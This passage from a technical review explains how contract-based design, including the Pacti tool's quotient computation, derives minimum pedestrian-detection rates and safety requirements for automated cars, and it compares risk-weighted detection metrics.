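The 2018 paper applies the formula to a car that follows another at a distance set by the driver. The system contract requires the gap to stay within limits that depend on speed. The known cruise controller holds the set distance to within some tolerance. The simplified quotient requires this tolerance to be smaller than the margin between the set distance and the nearer limit. If the limits are 20 and 30 metres and the driver chooses 24, the tolerance must be under 4 metres. The tolerance grows when the car's estimate of the leading car's motion gets worse, so the requirement on distance becomes a requirement on the quality of that estimate. Íncer Romeo and colleagues suggest meeting it by limiting delays on the radio link between the cars. Applying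 the formula took no judgement, but they had to choose the clause about tolerance themselves to get a result that someone could build.

*Failure-Tolerant Contract-Based Design of an Automated Valet Parking System*, by Graebener, Phan-Minh and colleagues (2021), uses the quotient to find what a garage must require of its customers. The three known software components are a supervisor that accepts cars and assigns spaces, a planner that chooses paths, and a tracker that drives the cars. The system contract makes no assumptions and guarantees that there are no collisions and that every working car eventually returns to its owner.

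The researchers divided this contract by the composition of the three components and described the resulting quotient in words. Customers must drop their cars off correctly, leave the controls alone, eventually ask for the car and collect it, avoid blocking paths forever, and do nothing that would lead to a collision. The researchers then showed that their contract for customers, which also confines pedestrians to walkable areas, refines this quotient. The quotient therefore places conditions on people even though the system contract assumed nothing. Engineers cannot design people to meet these conditions, so the garage's safety depends on whether real customers behave this way, which cannot be determined algebraically.

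### How Pacti makes the quotient usable

Software can evaluate the quotient formula for any pair of contracts, but the output is hard to use. Take the small example with which Incer, Badithela and colleagues (2023), in *Pacti*, introduce their tool for computing with contracts. For an input i ≤ 1, the system must produce an output o′ ≤ 2i + 1. The known part accepts i ≤ 2 and produces o ≤ 2i. The missing part takes o as its input and produces o′. Without simplification, the quotient assumes

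i ≤ 1 and (i > 2 or o ≤ 2i)

and guarantees

(i ≤ 2 and o′ ≤ 2i + 1) or i > 1 or (i ≤ 2 and o > 2i).

Four inequalities have become eight, and the formula would grow again if engineers used it in another operation. More seriously, a supplier cannot build or test the missing component against a limit that depends on the variable i, because the component never receives that signal.

In Pacti, a contract's assumptions and guarantees are each a list of requirements that must all hold. In the first version, each requirement is a linear inequality. Every contract also names its inputs and outputs. Assumptions may refer only to inputs, and guarantees only to inputs and outputs. The exact quotient rarely meets these restrictions, so Pacti returns a refinement of it that does.

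For the example, the calculation runs as follows:

1. The missing part's input is o, which the known part produces and the system does not output. Its output is o′, which the system must produce and the known part does not.
2. The system's assumption i ≤ 1 implies the known part's assumption i ≤ 2, so the known part will work as promised. Pacti adds its guarantee, o ≤ 2i, to the assumptions.
3. The assumptions are now i ≤ 1 and o ≤ 2i. Eliminating i leaves o ≤ 2.
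4. The required guarantee is o′ ≤ 2i + 1. Since 2i is at least o, the stricter condition o′ ≤ o + 1 is enough, and it doesn't mention i.
5. The missing part must also secure the known part's assumption i ≤ 2. The system already assumes i ≤ 1, so Pacti drops this as redundant.

The missing part must therefore give o′ ≤ o + 1 whenever o ≤ 2. To check this, take any i ≤ 1. The known part gives o ≤ 2i ≤ 2, so the missing part's assumption holds and it gives o′ ≤ o + 1 ≤ 2i + 1.

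The replacement is sound because every refinement of the quotient also completes the system. Pacti may therefore widen the assumptions and tighten the guarantees, as it did when it replaced o′ ≤ 2i + 1 with o′ ≤ o + 1. Incer and colleagues prove that their procedure makes only such changes.

However, the result may no longer be the least demanding requirement. In the example, this makes no practical difference. If i = 1 and o = 1, the exact quotient permits o′ = 3, while Pacti's contract permits only 2. But a part that receives only o = 1 cannot distinguish this case from i = 0.5, for which the limit is 2.

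A small change to the example produces an actual loss. Suppose the known part has another output r that also never exceeds 2i, and the missing part receives both signals. It is then enough that o′ ≤ o + 1 or o′ ≤ r + 1. A list of requirements that must all hold cannot express this "or", so the tool must return something stricter, such as o′ ≤ o + 1, which rules out workable components. For a detector, this means that a minimum detection rate from Pacti is sufficient for the system contract, provided the controller's contract is correct, but a detector slightly below that rate may still be good enough for the car.

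Incer, Badithela and colleagues (2024) published a journal version of the work in *ACM Transactions on Cyber-Physical Systems*. Pacti is an open-source Python package, and the Complex Engineering Systems Laboratory at the University of Michigan lists applications of it from synthetic biology to space mission design. The variables can also be probabilities, and the 2023 paper uses them this way to derive minimum detection rates for a car approaching a crosswalk.

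### Contracts about time

Linear inequalities do not represent time, so they cannot express "the car always keeps its distance" or "the car keeps making progress". Several older tools can check such contracts if an engineer supplies them. For instance, *Assume/Guarantee Contracts for Dynamical Systems* (Sharf, Besselink and colleagues, 2020) links successive time steps with inequalities and uses linear programming to check whether one contract refines another. Computing the contract of a missing component is harder. Damera and colleagues do it for a temporal logic over continuous signals, but an engineer must then rewrite the result in terms of signals that the component can observe, and software checks the rewritten version.

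*Computing GR(1) Assume–Guarantee Contracts* (Narter, Zhao and Incer, October 2026) automates this step for contracts in GR(1), a restricted form of linear temporal logic. A GR(1) contract contains conditions on the start of a run, conditions that hold at every step (□), and conditions that hold infinitely often (□◇). Each condition may refer to a fixed number of future steps.

The restriction makes it harder to eliminate variables. Suppose the known part guarantees that a signal p switches on again and again, and the system needs p and another signal s to be on together again and again. If the missing part controls s but cannot observe p, it can guarantee this only by switching s on at some point and leaving it on. The exact requirement is therefore ◇□s, "eventually always s", which GR(1) cannot express. Narter and colleagues again accept a stricter requirement. They treat each condition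 separately, look at a fixed window of time steps, and eliminate the hidden variables within it.

They prove that the results are sound, and tests on random formulas found no counterexample in 16,000 classifications. For the kind of elimination that produces a quotient's guarantees, the result was exact in only 35% of the nontrivial problems, so the method is often stricter than necessary. It can also become slow. On one family of Boolean test formulas, eliminating two variables took 0.06 seconds, six took 27 seconds, and eight took more than ten minutes.

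### The emergency braking supervisor

The main example is an automatic emergency braking system. A supervisor receives the distance d to an obstacle and a traffic condition. The condition is "urgent" up to 10 metres, "warning" from 10 to 15 metres, and "clear" beyond that. The supervisor sends the vehicle a speed command u and a mode (moving, decelerating or stopped). The vehicle's actual speed one second later is within 0.5 m/s of the command. The 10 and 15 metre thresholds come from an earlier study, and the other values are illustrative.

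The system contract requires that, one second later, the speed in m/s is at most d − 1, which leaves a metre of clearance if the car drives at that speed for a second. It also requires the car to reach at least 1.5 m/s again and again when the road is clear. Dividing this contract by the vehicle's contract gives the requirement on the supervisor:

| Requirement on the supervisor | Source |
|---|---|
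| u is between 0 and 6 m/s | Vehicle's assumptions |
| u is 0 in stopped mode, at most 3 when decelerating and at least 2 when moving | Vehicle's assumptions |
| u is at most d − 1.5 | System's speed limit, less the vehicle's 0.5 m/s error |
| Again and again, the road is clear and u is at least 2 | System's progress requirement, plus the vehicle's 0.5 m/s error |
| Moving mode recurs again and again | Vehicle's assumptions |

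Pacti took less than a second in total to compute this quotient and a composition of the system's components. It also confirmed that an existing supervisor meets the requirement.

The requirement is much looser than that supervisor's rules. The supervisor commands a stop whenever an obstacle is within 10 metres, while the quotient permits a command of 3.5 m/s at 5 metres. The car could then travel at 4 m/s and be 1 metre from a stationary obstacle a second later. That meets the system contract, but the contract assumes that d never falls below 1.5 metres. Once that assumption fails, the supervisor has no further obligations. The contracts treat distance as an outside input, although the car's speed helps determine it. The quotient is correct for the system contract as written, but that contract covers only the next second. A usable version would need a limit based on the full braking distance.

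When Pacti composed the supervisor and vehicle contracts, it added an assumption that neither contained: obstacles are at least 20 metres away whenever the road is clear. The assumption is needed because the road also counts as clear at 15 to 20 metres, where the supervisor may command less than 2 m/s in moving mode, which the vehicle doesn't accept. In the example, the measured distance is always correct, so the quotient gives a requirement on the supervisor and none on the detector.

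### When a quotient is undefined or impossible to meet

The set formula always produces an answer, but Pacti rejects some pairs of contracts. It returns an error if an output of the known part is also an input of the whole system. This can easily happen with a car, for example when the system contract lists speed as an input and the controller's contract lists it as an output. The quotient is then undefined until an engineer corrects the system contract. Pacti also does not compose two parts that drive each other's inputs if their assumptions restrict those shared signals. A car's detector and controller form such a closed loop, so engineers have to choose variables that break it.

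A quotient can also be well defined but impossible to meet. Suppose the system in Pacti's small example must also keep o′ at or above 2i. The missing part receives only o, and i could be as high as 1, so o′ would have to be at least 2. But o′ must also be at most o + 1, so no value works when o is below 1. A part that received i could meet the system contract by outputting 2i. Engineers could give the missing part that signal, improve the known part so that o tracks 2i more closely, or relax the system contract. They would have similar options if a quotient required a detection rate above 100%.

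The set formula does not reveal such cases, because it does not test whether a device with access only to its inputs could produce the required behaviours. The GR(1) procedure can make the opposite error and report that a satisfiable requirement is impossible. Narter and colleagues show a case where it returns "false", a requirement that nothing can meet, although the exact answer is a satisfiable GR(1) formula that depends on a time step outside the procedure's window. When the tool reports an impossible requirement, engineers should therefore check whether the contracts conflict before they redesign the car.

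## Minimum detection rates for a car approaching a crosswalk

Incer and colleagues used Pacti to derive minimum detection rates for a car approaching a crosswalk. In their example, the detector must recognise a pedestrian about 96% of the time from 1 unit away, 71% from 5 units and 60% from 7 units or more. The target probabilities are illustrative and far below what a real car would need. The calculation is short enough to check by hand, and the result depends mostly on the two contracts the researchers started from.

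### What the whole car must achieve

The system contract assumes that the distance d to the crosswalk is between 1 and 10 units. It guarantees a minimum satisfaction probability for each of the three things that might be there:

P_ped ≥ 0.99(1 − 0.1d)

P_obj ≥ 0.8(1 − 0.1d)

P_emp ≥ 0.95(1 − 0.1d)

P_ped is the probability that the car stops correctly for a pedestrian. P_obj and P_emp are the probabilities that it correctly doesn't stop for another object or an empty crosswalk. At d = 1 their minimums are 89.1%, 72% and 85.5%, and all three fall to zero at d = 10. According to *Evaluating Perception for System-Level Task Requirements*, the decline is deliberate and allows the car to do worse far from the crosswalk.

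In these contracts, the detector takes the distance as input and outputs detection rates, written TP for "true positive". The controller takes those rates as input and outputs the satisfaction probabilities. No real detector outputs its own detection rate, but treating the rate as a signal lets engineers write linear inequalities for probabilities as they do for speeds and distances.

### Fitting a line to the controller

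The controller has a separate part for each class the detector can report, and each part meets its requirement if perception is perfect. To write a contract for imperfect perception, the researchers needed the satisfaction probability as a function of the detection rate, and they estimated it with the Markov chain method.

This probability depends on both the detection rate and what the detector reports when it fails to recognise the pedestrian. In the 2021 model by Badithela and colleagues, a car that starts at speed 10 has to slow down on all ten steps. If the detector recognises the pedestrian 80% of the time and reports another object the rest of the time, the car still slows on the first nine steps, and it stops correctly with probability 80%. If the detector instead reports nothing when it misses the pedestrian, all ten reports must be right, and the probability falls to 0.8¹⁰, or 11%.

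Incer and colleagues therefore fixed a detection rate, tried several ways of dividing the errors between the two wrong reports, and computed the satisfaction probability for each. They repeated this for other detection rates. A linear program, which optimises a linear expression subject to linear inequalities, then found the line a·TP + b that stays on or below all the computed points while lying as close to them as possible. The results were:

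| At the crosswalk | Assumed detection rate | Guaranteed probability | With a perfect detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian | at least 60% | 1.58·TP − 0.622 | 95.8% |
| Other object | at least 30% | 0.068·TP + 0.93 | 99.8% |
| Nothing | at least 60% | 0.2·TP + 0.799 | 99.9% |

The lines apply only to the range of detection rates that the researchers sampled, so each contract assumes a minimum rate. Even within that range, the linear program checks only the sampled points, so a mix of errors they didn't sample could give a probability below the line. Engineers can reduce this risk with little extra work by always sampling the two extreme cases, in which all the errors are of one kind.

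### Deriving the detector's minimum

The controller might achieve no more than its contract guarantees. For a pedestrian, the guaranteed probability must therefore be at least as high as the required one:

1.58·TP_ped − 0.622 ≥ 0.99 − 0.099d

1.58·TP_ped ≥ 1.612 − 0.099d

TP_ped ≥ 1.02 − 0.063d

The quotient must also secure the controller's own assumption, TP_ped ≥ 0.6. This floor becomes the stricter condition at d = 6.7. With unrounded coefficients, the minimums are:

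| Distance d | Required probability of stopping correctly | Minimum detection rate for pedestrians |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 89.1% | 95.8% |
| 2 | 79.2% | 89.5% |
| 3 | 69.3% | 83.2% |
| 4 | 59.4% | 77.0% |
| 5 | 49.5% | 70.7% |
| 6 | 39.6% | 64.4% |
| 7 | 29.7% | 60% (floor) |
| 10 | 0% | 60% (floor) |

Pacti's simplifications can make a quotient stricter than necessary, but not here, because eliminating P_ped leaves exactly the condition on TP_ped and d that the two contracts imply. Any minimum in the table that is too strict or too lenient is therefore due to those contracts.

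Rounding introduces a small error. The published formula, 1.02 − 0.063d, gives 95.7% at d = 1. At that detection rate the controller guarantees 89.0%, short of the required 89.1%. The shortfall hardly matters in an illustration, but a real car might be allowed to fail only once in 1,000 approaches. Engineers should round minimum detection rates up, because an error of 0.1 percentage points would equal that whole allowance.

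### Other objects and empty crosswalks

The same algebra for other objects gives TP_obj ≥ −1.91 − 1.18d, which every detector meets. Even at the 30% floor, the controller guarantees 95%, and the system contract never requires more than 72%. For an empty crosswalk, the result is TP_emp ≥ 0.755 − 0.475d. That is 28% at d = 1 and less at greater distances, so the 60% floor is always stricter. Only the floors remain:

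TP_obj ≥ 0.3 and TP_emp ≥ 0.6

These minimum rates come from where the sampling stopped, not from any safety need, and a wider range might have produced lower ones. The same is true of the pedestrian minimum, so a detector with a 50% detection rate at d = 10 would violate its contract even though the system contract requires nothing at that distance.

The detection rate matters little for other objects and empty road because the car should drive on in both cases. If the detector mistakes a litter bin for empty road, the car still does the right thing. The car stops wrongly only when the detector reports a pedestrian who isn't there, and TP_obj doesn't measure how often that happens. A detector that recognises 30% of other objects might report the remaining 70% as empty road, which is harmless, or as pedestrians, which would stop the car each time.

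For a car with a maximum speed of 1, only the last report before the crosswalk matters. With the second detector, this car would stop wrongly on 70% of approaches. The controller contract guarantees that the car correctly keeps driving at least 95% of the time, so the contract can't be valid for this car and detector. A direct limit on false pedestrian reports would be a more useful requirement than either minimum detection rate.

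### The missing starting speed

The controller contracts have no variable for the car's speed, although the satisfaction probability depends heavily on it. At the 2021 model's detection rate of 67%, the pedestrian contract guarantees that the car stops correctly at least 43% of the time, but a car that starts at speed 10 does so only 9% of the time.

The contract for other objects fails at the opposite extreme. When the detector recognises 73% of other objects, the contract guarantees that the car correctly drives on at least 98% of the time, but the 2021 model gives a figure of 87% for a car with a maximum speed of 1.

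The contracts must therefore describe a car between these two, and their assumptions should include its starting and maximum speeds. Otherwise, an engineer could apply the derived detection rates to a faster car, for which they are too low.

### When even a perfect detector falls short

With a perfect detector, the pedestrian contract guarantees only 1.58 − 0.622 = 95.8%, which is 4.2 percentage points below the true figure. The true figure is 100% because the controller is correct under perfect perception, provided the car starts from a position and speed that allow it to stop.

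This makes no difference to the published example, which never requires more than 89.1%. But a target of 95% would need a detection rate of 99.5%, and no detector could meet a target above 95.8%. If the system contract required 99% at every distance, the quotient would be

TP_ped ≥ (0.99 + 0.622) / 1.58 = 1.02,

or a detection rate of 102%. The same 1.02 is the constant in the published formula, where the distance term brings it below 100%.

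An engineer who accepted this result might redesign the controller or reject the detector, but the fault is in the line. A separate experiment in *Evaluating Perception for System-Level Task Requirements* supports this. The researchers generated 20 random confusion matrices for each of a range of pedestrian detection rates and computed the satisfaction probability, which was close to 1 once the detection rate exceeded 99%.

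### Why the minimum falls with distance

The derived contract is strict near the crosswalk and lenient further away only because the system contract includes the factor (1 − 0.1d). Without that factor, the minimum detection rate would be the same at every distance. The pattern looks sensible because detection is usually harder further away, but the derivation gives no evidence that distant misses matter less.

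For some cars, detection rates at long range matter as much as those at short range. Suppose a car starts 10 cells from its stopping point at speed 4. It needs 4 + 3 + 2 + 1 = 10 cells to stop, so it must slow down at every step, and it receives detector reports at distances of 10, 6, 3 and 1. If the detector's only error is to report nothing, a single miss makes the car speed up and overshoot. The probability of stopping correctly is the product of the four detection rates, so a low rate at 10 cells does as much harm as a low rate at 1.

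With a detector that exactly meets the minimum at each of these distances, the probability that the car stops correctly is 0.6 × 0.644 × 0.832 × 0.958, or 31%. The car fails on more than two-thirds of approaches and still satisfies the system contract, which requires nothing at d = 10. This car tolerates missed detections less well than the one in the case study. At a constant detection rate of 90%, it stops correctly 66% of the time, compared with the 80% that the published controller contract guarantees. But the system contract has the same weakness for both cars. The required probability should not fall to zero with distance, because a pedestrian needs the car to stop however far away it started.

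### One detection rate for the whole approach

The derived requirement also does not match the controller contract it comes from. The contract describes a detector with the same detection rate at every step of the approach, but the derived minimum varies with distance. A detector team would naturally read that minimum as the rate to achieve at each distance.

That reading is probably safe here. The minimum rises as the car gets closer, so a detector that meets it at every distance always meets at least the minimum for the starting distance. If better detection never makes the car less likely to stop correctly, the satisfaction probability is at least as high as with one constant rate. But that condition can fail. For example, if the controller brakes as late as possible for a pedestrian, a mistaken report of another object could slow the car early and leave more room for later errors. Engineers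 would need to check the condition for their own controller, because the contracts don't cover it.

If the detector has the same detection rate at all distances, that rate must be at least 95.8%, the strictest requirement in the table.

Checking a minimum that varies this finely also takes more detailed data than confusion matrices usually provide. The nuScenes results for PointPillars are in ten-metre bands. If one unit is a metre, the contract's entire range falls in the first band, where the detection rate is 64%, so the data can't show whether the detector does better at 1 metre than at 5.

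### Using several lines, or none

A single line is a poor description of some cars. For the car that needs ten correct reports in a row, with a detector whose only error is to report nothing, the satisfaction probability is TP¹⁰. This is 11% at a detection rate of 80%, 35% at 90% and 100% at 100%, so the curve is steepest at the end that matters most. Over the range from 60% to 100%, the line that stays below the curve and is closest to it on average touches it at 80%:

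P ≥ 1.342·TP − 0.966

For a perfect detector, this line guarantees only that P is at least 38%. Guaranteeing 99% with the same line would require a detection rate of 146%. A second line, P ≥ 10·TP − 9, touches the curve at a detection rate of 100% and lowers the requirement to 99.9%. The exact requirement, 0.99^(1/10), is also 99.9% to one decimal place.

Pacti can store both lines in one controller contract because both are true. Computing the quotient is less convenient, because only one line needs to reach the required probability and a Pacti contract can't express "or". If the required probability varies with distance, engineers would have to divide the distances into ranges and compute a separate quotient for each, using whichever line gives the lower minimum in that range.

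With a controller that stops after any one detection, a single line causes a different error by setting the required detection rate too high. With three independent looks, the satisfaction probability is 1 − (1 − TP)³, which rises steeply at first and then levels off. The best single line over the same range joins the ends of this curve, so it correctly gives 100% for a perfect detector but is too low between the ends. For a 99% target, the line requires a detection rate of 93.8% when 78.5% would be enough, so a detector team could spend months on an improvement that the car doesn't need.

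Engineers can avoid lines when the detector is the only missing component. For each detection rate on a fine grid, they can compute the lowest satisfaction probability over all mixes of errors. They can then choose the lowest rate such that it and every higher rate meet the target. This removes the artificial 95.8% ceiling, but it still uses the Markov chain's assumption that errors are independent from step to step.

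The chain can use a different confusion matrix for each distance band, which gives a set of acceptable combinations of near and far detection rates. The car that receives four reports meets a 99% target if all four detection rates are 99.75%. If the detector achieves only 99.5% at distances of 10 and 6, it needs 99.999% at distances of 3 and 1.

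## Which missed detections should count

To test a detector against the minimum detection rate of 95.7% derived for the crosswalk, engineers have to specify which pedestrians count. Otherwise, a detector could reach that rate on recordings full of people walking behind the car and still miss many of those who step out in front of it. The choice of which objects to count can change a measured rate by more than ten percentage points.

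### Splitting the matrix by distance

The simplest refinement is a separate confusion matrix for each range of distances. Engineers group the annotated objects by distance, fill in a matrix for each group, and divide each column by its total to get probabilities.

*Evaluating Perception for System-Level Task Requirements* (Badithela et al., 2024) measures the detection rate of PointPillars on nuScenes in ten-metre distance bands. The rate for pedestrians was 64% within 10 metres, 66% at 11–20 metres, 62% at 21–30 and 60% at 31–40. The data contain no pedestrians beyond 40 metres. The rate for other objects fell more steeply, from 90% within 10 metres to 62% at 41–50 metres.

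The pedestrian rate hardly changes with distance, which is odd because a person 5 metres away reflects far more laser points than one at 35 metres. The matching rule may explain this, since it compares orientation as well as position. Lidar data make it hard to tell which way a pedestrian is facing, so some of the misses may be people whom the detector found but assigned the wrong orientation. Such errors would not affect a car that stops for pedestrians whichever way they face.

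### Labels that match the planner's decisions

A planner that stops for a group of pedestrians doesn't need an exact count. If five people are waiting 15 metres away and the detector finds three, the car still stops, but a matrix with class labels records two misses. Satisfaction probabilities based on class labels are therefore pessimistic.

Badithela and colleagues replace the class labels with statements such as "there is a pedestrian". For each frame and distance band, they list the statements that are true and the statements that the detector's reports imply, then add one to the matching cell of the matrix. Two statements, one for pedestrians and one for other objects, give four possible labels: neither, pedestrian only, object only, or both. The five people now produce a single correct entry. With n statements there are 2ⁿ labels, so a planner that also treats cyclists differently needs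 eight.

This version has the opposite fault. A distance band is a ring around the whole car, and one detected pedestrian anywhere in the ring makes the statement true. If the detector finds someone behind the car but misses someone on the crosswalk at the same distance, the matrix records a success, so the resulting satisfaction probabilities are too high.

The third version divides each ring into patches about as wide as a car and compares the statements patch by patch, so a detection behind the car can no longer make up for a miss in front of it. Each patch is 2.5 metres wide, so at a distance of 20 metres it spans 2.5/20 = 0.125 radians and the ring has about 50 patches. (The chapter prints this fraction upside down, which would make one patch larger than the full circle.)

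The published counts allow a direct comparison. The last two columns below give the share of rings or patches containing a pedestrian in which the detector reported at least one:

| Distance | Single pedestrians | Whole rings | Patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–10 m | 64% | 69% | 65% |
| 11–20 m | 66% | 78% | 65% |
| 21–30 m | 62% | 77% | 63% |
| 31–40 m | 60% | 72% | 60% |

The patch rates are close to those for single pedestrians because few patches contain a crowd. At 11–20 metres, there are 1.6 pedestrians per occupied patch, compared with 3.4 per occupied ring. In the chapter's simulations, patches give satisfaction probabilities between those from class labels and those from whole rings.

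Patches are the best of the three for this car, but each is ten metres deep, so a patch can count as detected when the detector finds a pedestrian at the back and misses one at the front. The matrices also leave out every empty patch that the detector correctly reported as empty. Within 10 metres, the column for empty patches contains 176 false alarms and no correct reports. Dividing the column by its total would give a false-alarm rate of 100%, so engineers would have to count the empty patches before using that column.

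### How far the rates fall short

With any of these labels, PointPillars gives low satisfaction probabilities. In the earlier test with random matrices, the probability of stopping correctly came close to 1 only above a 99% detection rate, because errors accumulate when the controller acts on each report separately. For example, if a car at speed 6 must slow down on six steps in a row and its detector's only error is to report nothing, the car stops correctly 7% of the time at a detection rate of 64%, 94% of the time at 99%, and 99.4% of the time at 99.9%.

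Safety targets for such systems are often between 1 − 10⁻⁶ and 1 − 10⁻⁹. This car would meet the easier target only if its detector missed fewer than about 1.7 pedestrians in ten million. The measured miss rate of 36% is about two million times that limit.

### Newer detectors

PointPillars is an old model, so its rates are mainly of historical interest. *EviScope* (Lyu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested a recent camera-radar detector on recordings made from trucks. The detector found about 90% of objects within 25 metres, 80% at 25–50 metres, and 75% at both 50–100 and 100–150 metres. These figures cover all classes, not just pedestrians, and count an object as found if any prediction falls within 2 metres of it, however low the detector's confidence. A car that acted on all low-confidence predictions would often brake for objects that aren't there, and the detection rates at a usable confidence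 threshold would be lower.

Distance explains only part of the variation in detection rates. Lyu and colleagues detected 71% of objects with no radar returns and 90% of those with more than fifteen. Visibility matters even more for pedestrians. In *Occlusion for Free* (2026), a detector missed 3% of fully visible pedestrians in the KITTI data and 27% of largely hidden ones, although the hidden ones were on average less than 4 metres further away. If one pedestrian in ten is largely hidden and the rest are fully visible, this detector's overall detection rate is 94.6%, even though its rate for the largely hidden ones is only 73%. A requirement should therefore set separate minimum detection rates by visibility as well as by distance.

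Whether a missed detection of a hidden pedestrian should count depends partly on the planner. Hoss (2023) points out in *Checklist to Define the Identification of TP, FP, and FN Object Detections* that a test need not require the detector to report road users behind an obstruction if the planner already accounts for the possibility that someone may be there.

### Zones where a collision is possible

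Distance bands treat a car driving away and a car approaching head-on as equally important if they are at the same distance. In *Interaction-Dynamics-Aware Perception Zones for Obstacle Detection Safety Evaluation*, Topan, Leung and colleagues (2022) instead ask whether the other vehicle could hit the automated car before it stops. They define the safety zone as the set of positions, headings and speeds from which the other vehicle could do so.

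They compute the zone with Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, a method from control theory that works backwards from the collision. It starts with all the states in which the two vehicles overlap. A slightly earlier state belongs to the zone if some combination of steering and acceleration by the two vehicles could lead from it into the set already found. Repeating this step back to the moment of detection gives the whole zone. In practice, a solver calculates, for each state z, the smallest separation V(z) that the vehicles could reach from there, with negative values for overlap. The zone is every state where V(z) < 0.

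The calculation assumes that both vehicles steer towards each other if they can. Topan and colleagues chose this pessimistic assumption to make the zone complete, meaning it contains every vehicle that could cause a collision. The zone may also contain vehicles that couldn't, which only makes the requirement on the detector stricter than necessary.

In their example, the automated car takes 0.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 3.5 m/s². The other vehicle can accelerate or brake at up to 4.5 m/s², cannot reverse, and has a top speed of 20 m/s. Suppose the automated car is travelling at 10 m/s. It covers 5 metres while reacting and 10²/(2 × 3.5) = 14.3 metres while braking, so it stops after 19.3 metres and 3.4 seconds. If both vehicles stay in one straight line, the zone ahead can be worked out by hand:

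| Vehicle ahead | What it could do in 3.4 seconds | Zone extends to a gap of |
|---|---|---|
| Approaching at 10 m/s | Speed up and cover 56 m | 75 m |
| Stationary, facing the car | Start moving and cover 25 m | 45 m |
| Stationary, facing away | Stay where it is | 19 m |
| Driving away at 10 m/s | Brake to a stop in 11 m | 8 m |
| Driving away at 20 m/s | Brake, but stay faster than the car | No gap is short enough |

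The full calculation also allows steering, which can only enlarge the zone. A circle whose radius is the stopping distance plus an allowance for vehicle size would have a radius of 19 metres in every row. It would leave out an oncoming car 50 metres away and include a faster car pulling away.

Topan and colleagues tested the zone on false alarms. A phantom vehicle outside the zone can't make the car brake harder than 3.5 m/s², so it is harmless under their requirement. Of 4,644 false alarms from a nuScenes detector, the circle marked 305 as safety-critical and the reachability zone marked 35, including 13 that the circle missed. Topan and colleagues leave missed vehicles, pedestrians and cyclists to future work, though the same method should apply with different models of motion.

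The zone determines which objects to include in a detection rate, but not how high the rate must be. It also applies to each frame separately, so a one-frame miss counts as much as each frame of a three-second miss.

### Weighting misses by risk

Several metrics build collision risk into recall. *Risk Ranked Recall* (Bansal, Singh and colleagues, 2021) sorts objects into three ranks and calculates recall for each. An object poses an imminent risk if it and the car would collide at their current velocities. It poses a potential risk if the two could collide before the car stops, assuming each can accelerate in any direction at up to 7.5 m/s². The remaining objects form the third rank.

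In 24 sequences from the Waymo Open Dataset, only 952 of 27,973 objects posed a potential risk, and none posed an imminent one. Ordinary recall therefore almost entirely measures how well a detector finds objects that could not have hit the car. But the small number of relevant objects makes their detection rate harder to measure precisely, and recordings of normal driving provide no evidence about detection of objects that pose an imminent risk, the most dangerous rank.

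Other metrics give each object a weight w instead of a rank. In general form,

weighted recall = (sum of w over detected objects) / (sum of w over all objects).

Suppose one pedestrian in front of the car has a weight of 1 and nine on the pavement have a weight of 0.05 each. A detector that misses only the one in front has an ordinary recall of 90% and a weighted recall of 31%. Ceccarelli and Montecchi (2022), in *Evaluating Object (mis)Detection from a Safety and Reliability Perspective*, base the weights on an object's distance, how close it would come to the car at its current velocity, and how soon. They compared nine detectors on nuScenes, and in several settings the best detector under the standard ranking was not the best under theirs.

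Weights can also reflect how much harm a miss would do. *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* (Volk, Gamerdinger and colleagues, 2025; first version 2020) uses a factor of 0.9 for a missed object if a collision would have almost no effect, 0.5 if it could cause serious injury and 0 if it would probably be fatal. *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (2026) scores an error by the braking or steering involved. In one nuScenes scene, a phantom object requiring gentle braking at 1.5 m/s² for 24 frames scored worse than one requiring 6.4 m/s² for 3 frames, because the lost speed added up over more frames.

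Weighted scores help engineers compare detectors, but they are hard to use as derived requirements. The Markov chain takes as input the probability that the detector reports a given object, and weighted recall is not a probability. A weighted recall of 95% could mean that the detector misses many harmless objects or a few dangerous ones. Recall within a risk rank avoids this problem because it is still the share of real objects that the detector reports.

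### When the planner changes

All these refinements depend on how the car drives. The statement labels come from the planner's rules, and the safety zone is complete only if the car reacts within 0.5 seconds and brakes at 3.5 m/s² or more. Changing the planner can therefore change which misses matter, even if the detector stays the same.

A car's speed can greatly affect how many missed detections count. *Check Your Blind Spots* (2026) describes software that tests the planner with hypothetical objects to find where a real one would change its decision. On nuScenes frames that required braking, the initial set of detections included the decisive object 84.8% of the time. When the researchers doubled the car's speed in the calculation, this fell to 71.6%, and the number of frames that required braking rose from 928 to 2,481. The available manoeuvres also affect how critical a miss is. In an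 example from *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving*, a detector missed the car ahead for 38 frames. Avoiding it by braking would have required a deceleration of at least 10 m/s², but a gentle lane change would also have worked, so the miss is much less critical for a planner that can change lanes than for one that can only brake.

Bansal and colleagues argue against measuring importance through a particular planner, because the result inherits that planner's biases and can mix safety with getting to the destination. They prefer a physical model of what could collide, but such a model still contains assumptions about the car. Bansal and colleagues assume a braking rate of 7.5 m/s² and a delay of 0.1 seconds, so a car travelling at 10 m/s stops in about 1.5 seconds, less than half the time in the example by Topan and colleagues. An oncoming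 car 60 metres away at the same speed would count under Topan and colleagues' assumptions but not under Bansal and colleagues'.

There is also evidence that planner-independent metrics predict driving performance well. Hoss cites a study by Schreier and colleagues, who found that these metrics predicted it best and advised against relying on planner-based metrics alone. In *Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection*, Liao, Cheng and colleagues (2026) correlate several metrics with collision rates in simulation. The correlation is 0.70 for mean average precision and 0.93 for a score that also penalises boxes that are too far away or cover too little of the object. Neither uses the planner. These correlations support using such metrics to choose between detectors, but they do not give a minimum detection rate for a particular car.

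A derived requirement unavoidably depends on the planner, but engineers can limit that dependence by writing the assumptions into the controller's contract. If the contract guarantees a reaction time and a braking rate, a zone based on those values stays valid for every planner that meets them. A smaller zone requires a stricter guarantee. *Refining Obstacle Perception Safety Zones via Maneuver-Based Decomposition* (Topan, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reduced zones by up to 76% by including only collisions that could happen while the car completes a known manoeuvre, such as a lane change. That reduction no longer holds if the planner may abandon the manoeuvre halfway.

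When a new planner falls outside the guarantee, engineers can often reuse the old test data. If they have kept each object's position and speed and whether the detector found it, they can recalculate the zone and the detection rate without driving again. But the new planner will put the car in different situations. If it passes parked cars faster than the old one, the recordings will contain too few cases of pedestrians appearing suddenly while the car is travelling at that speed.

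## Trading detector accuracy against cautious control

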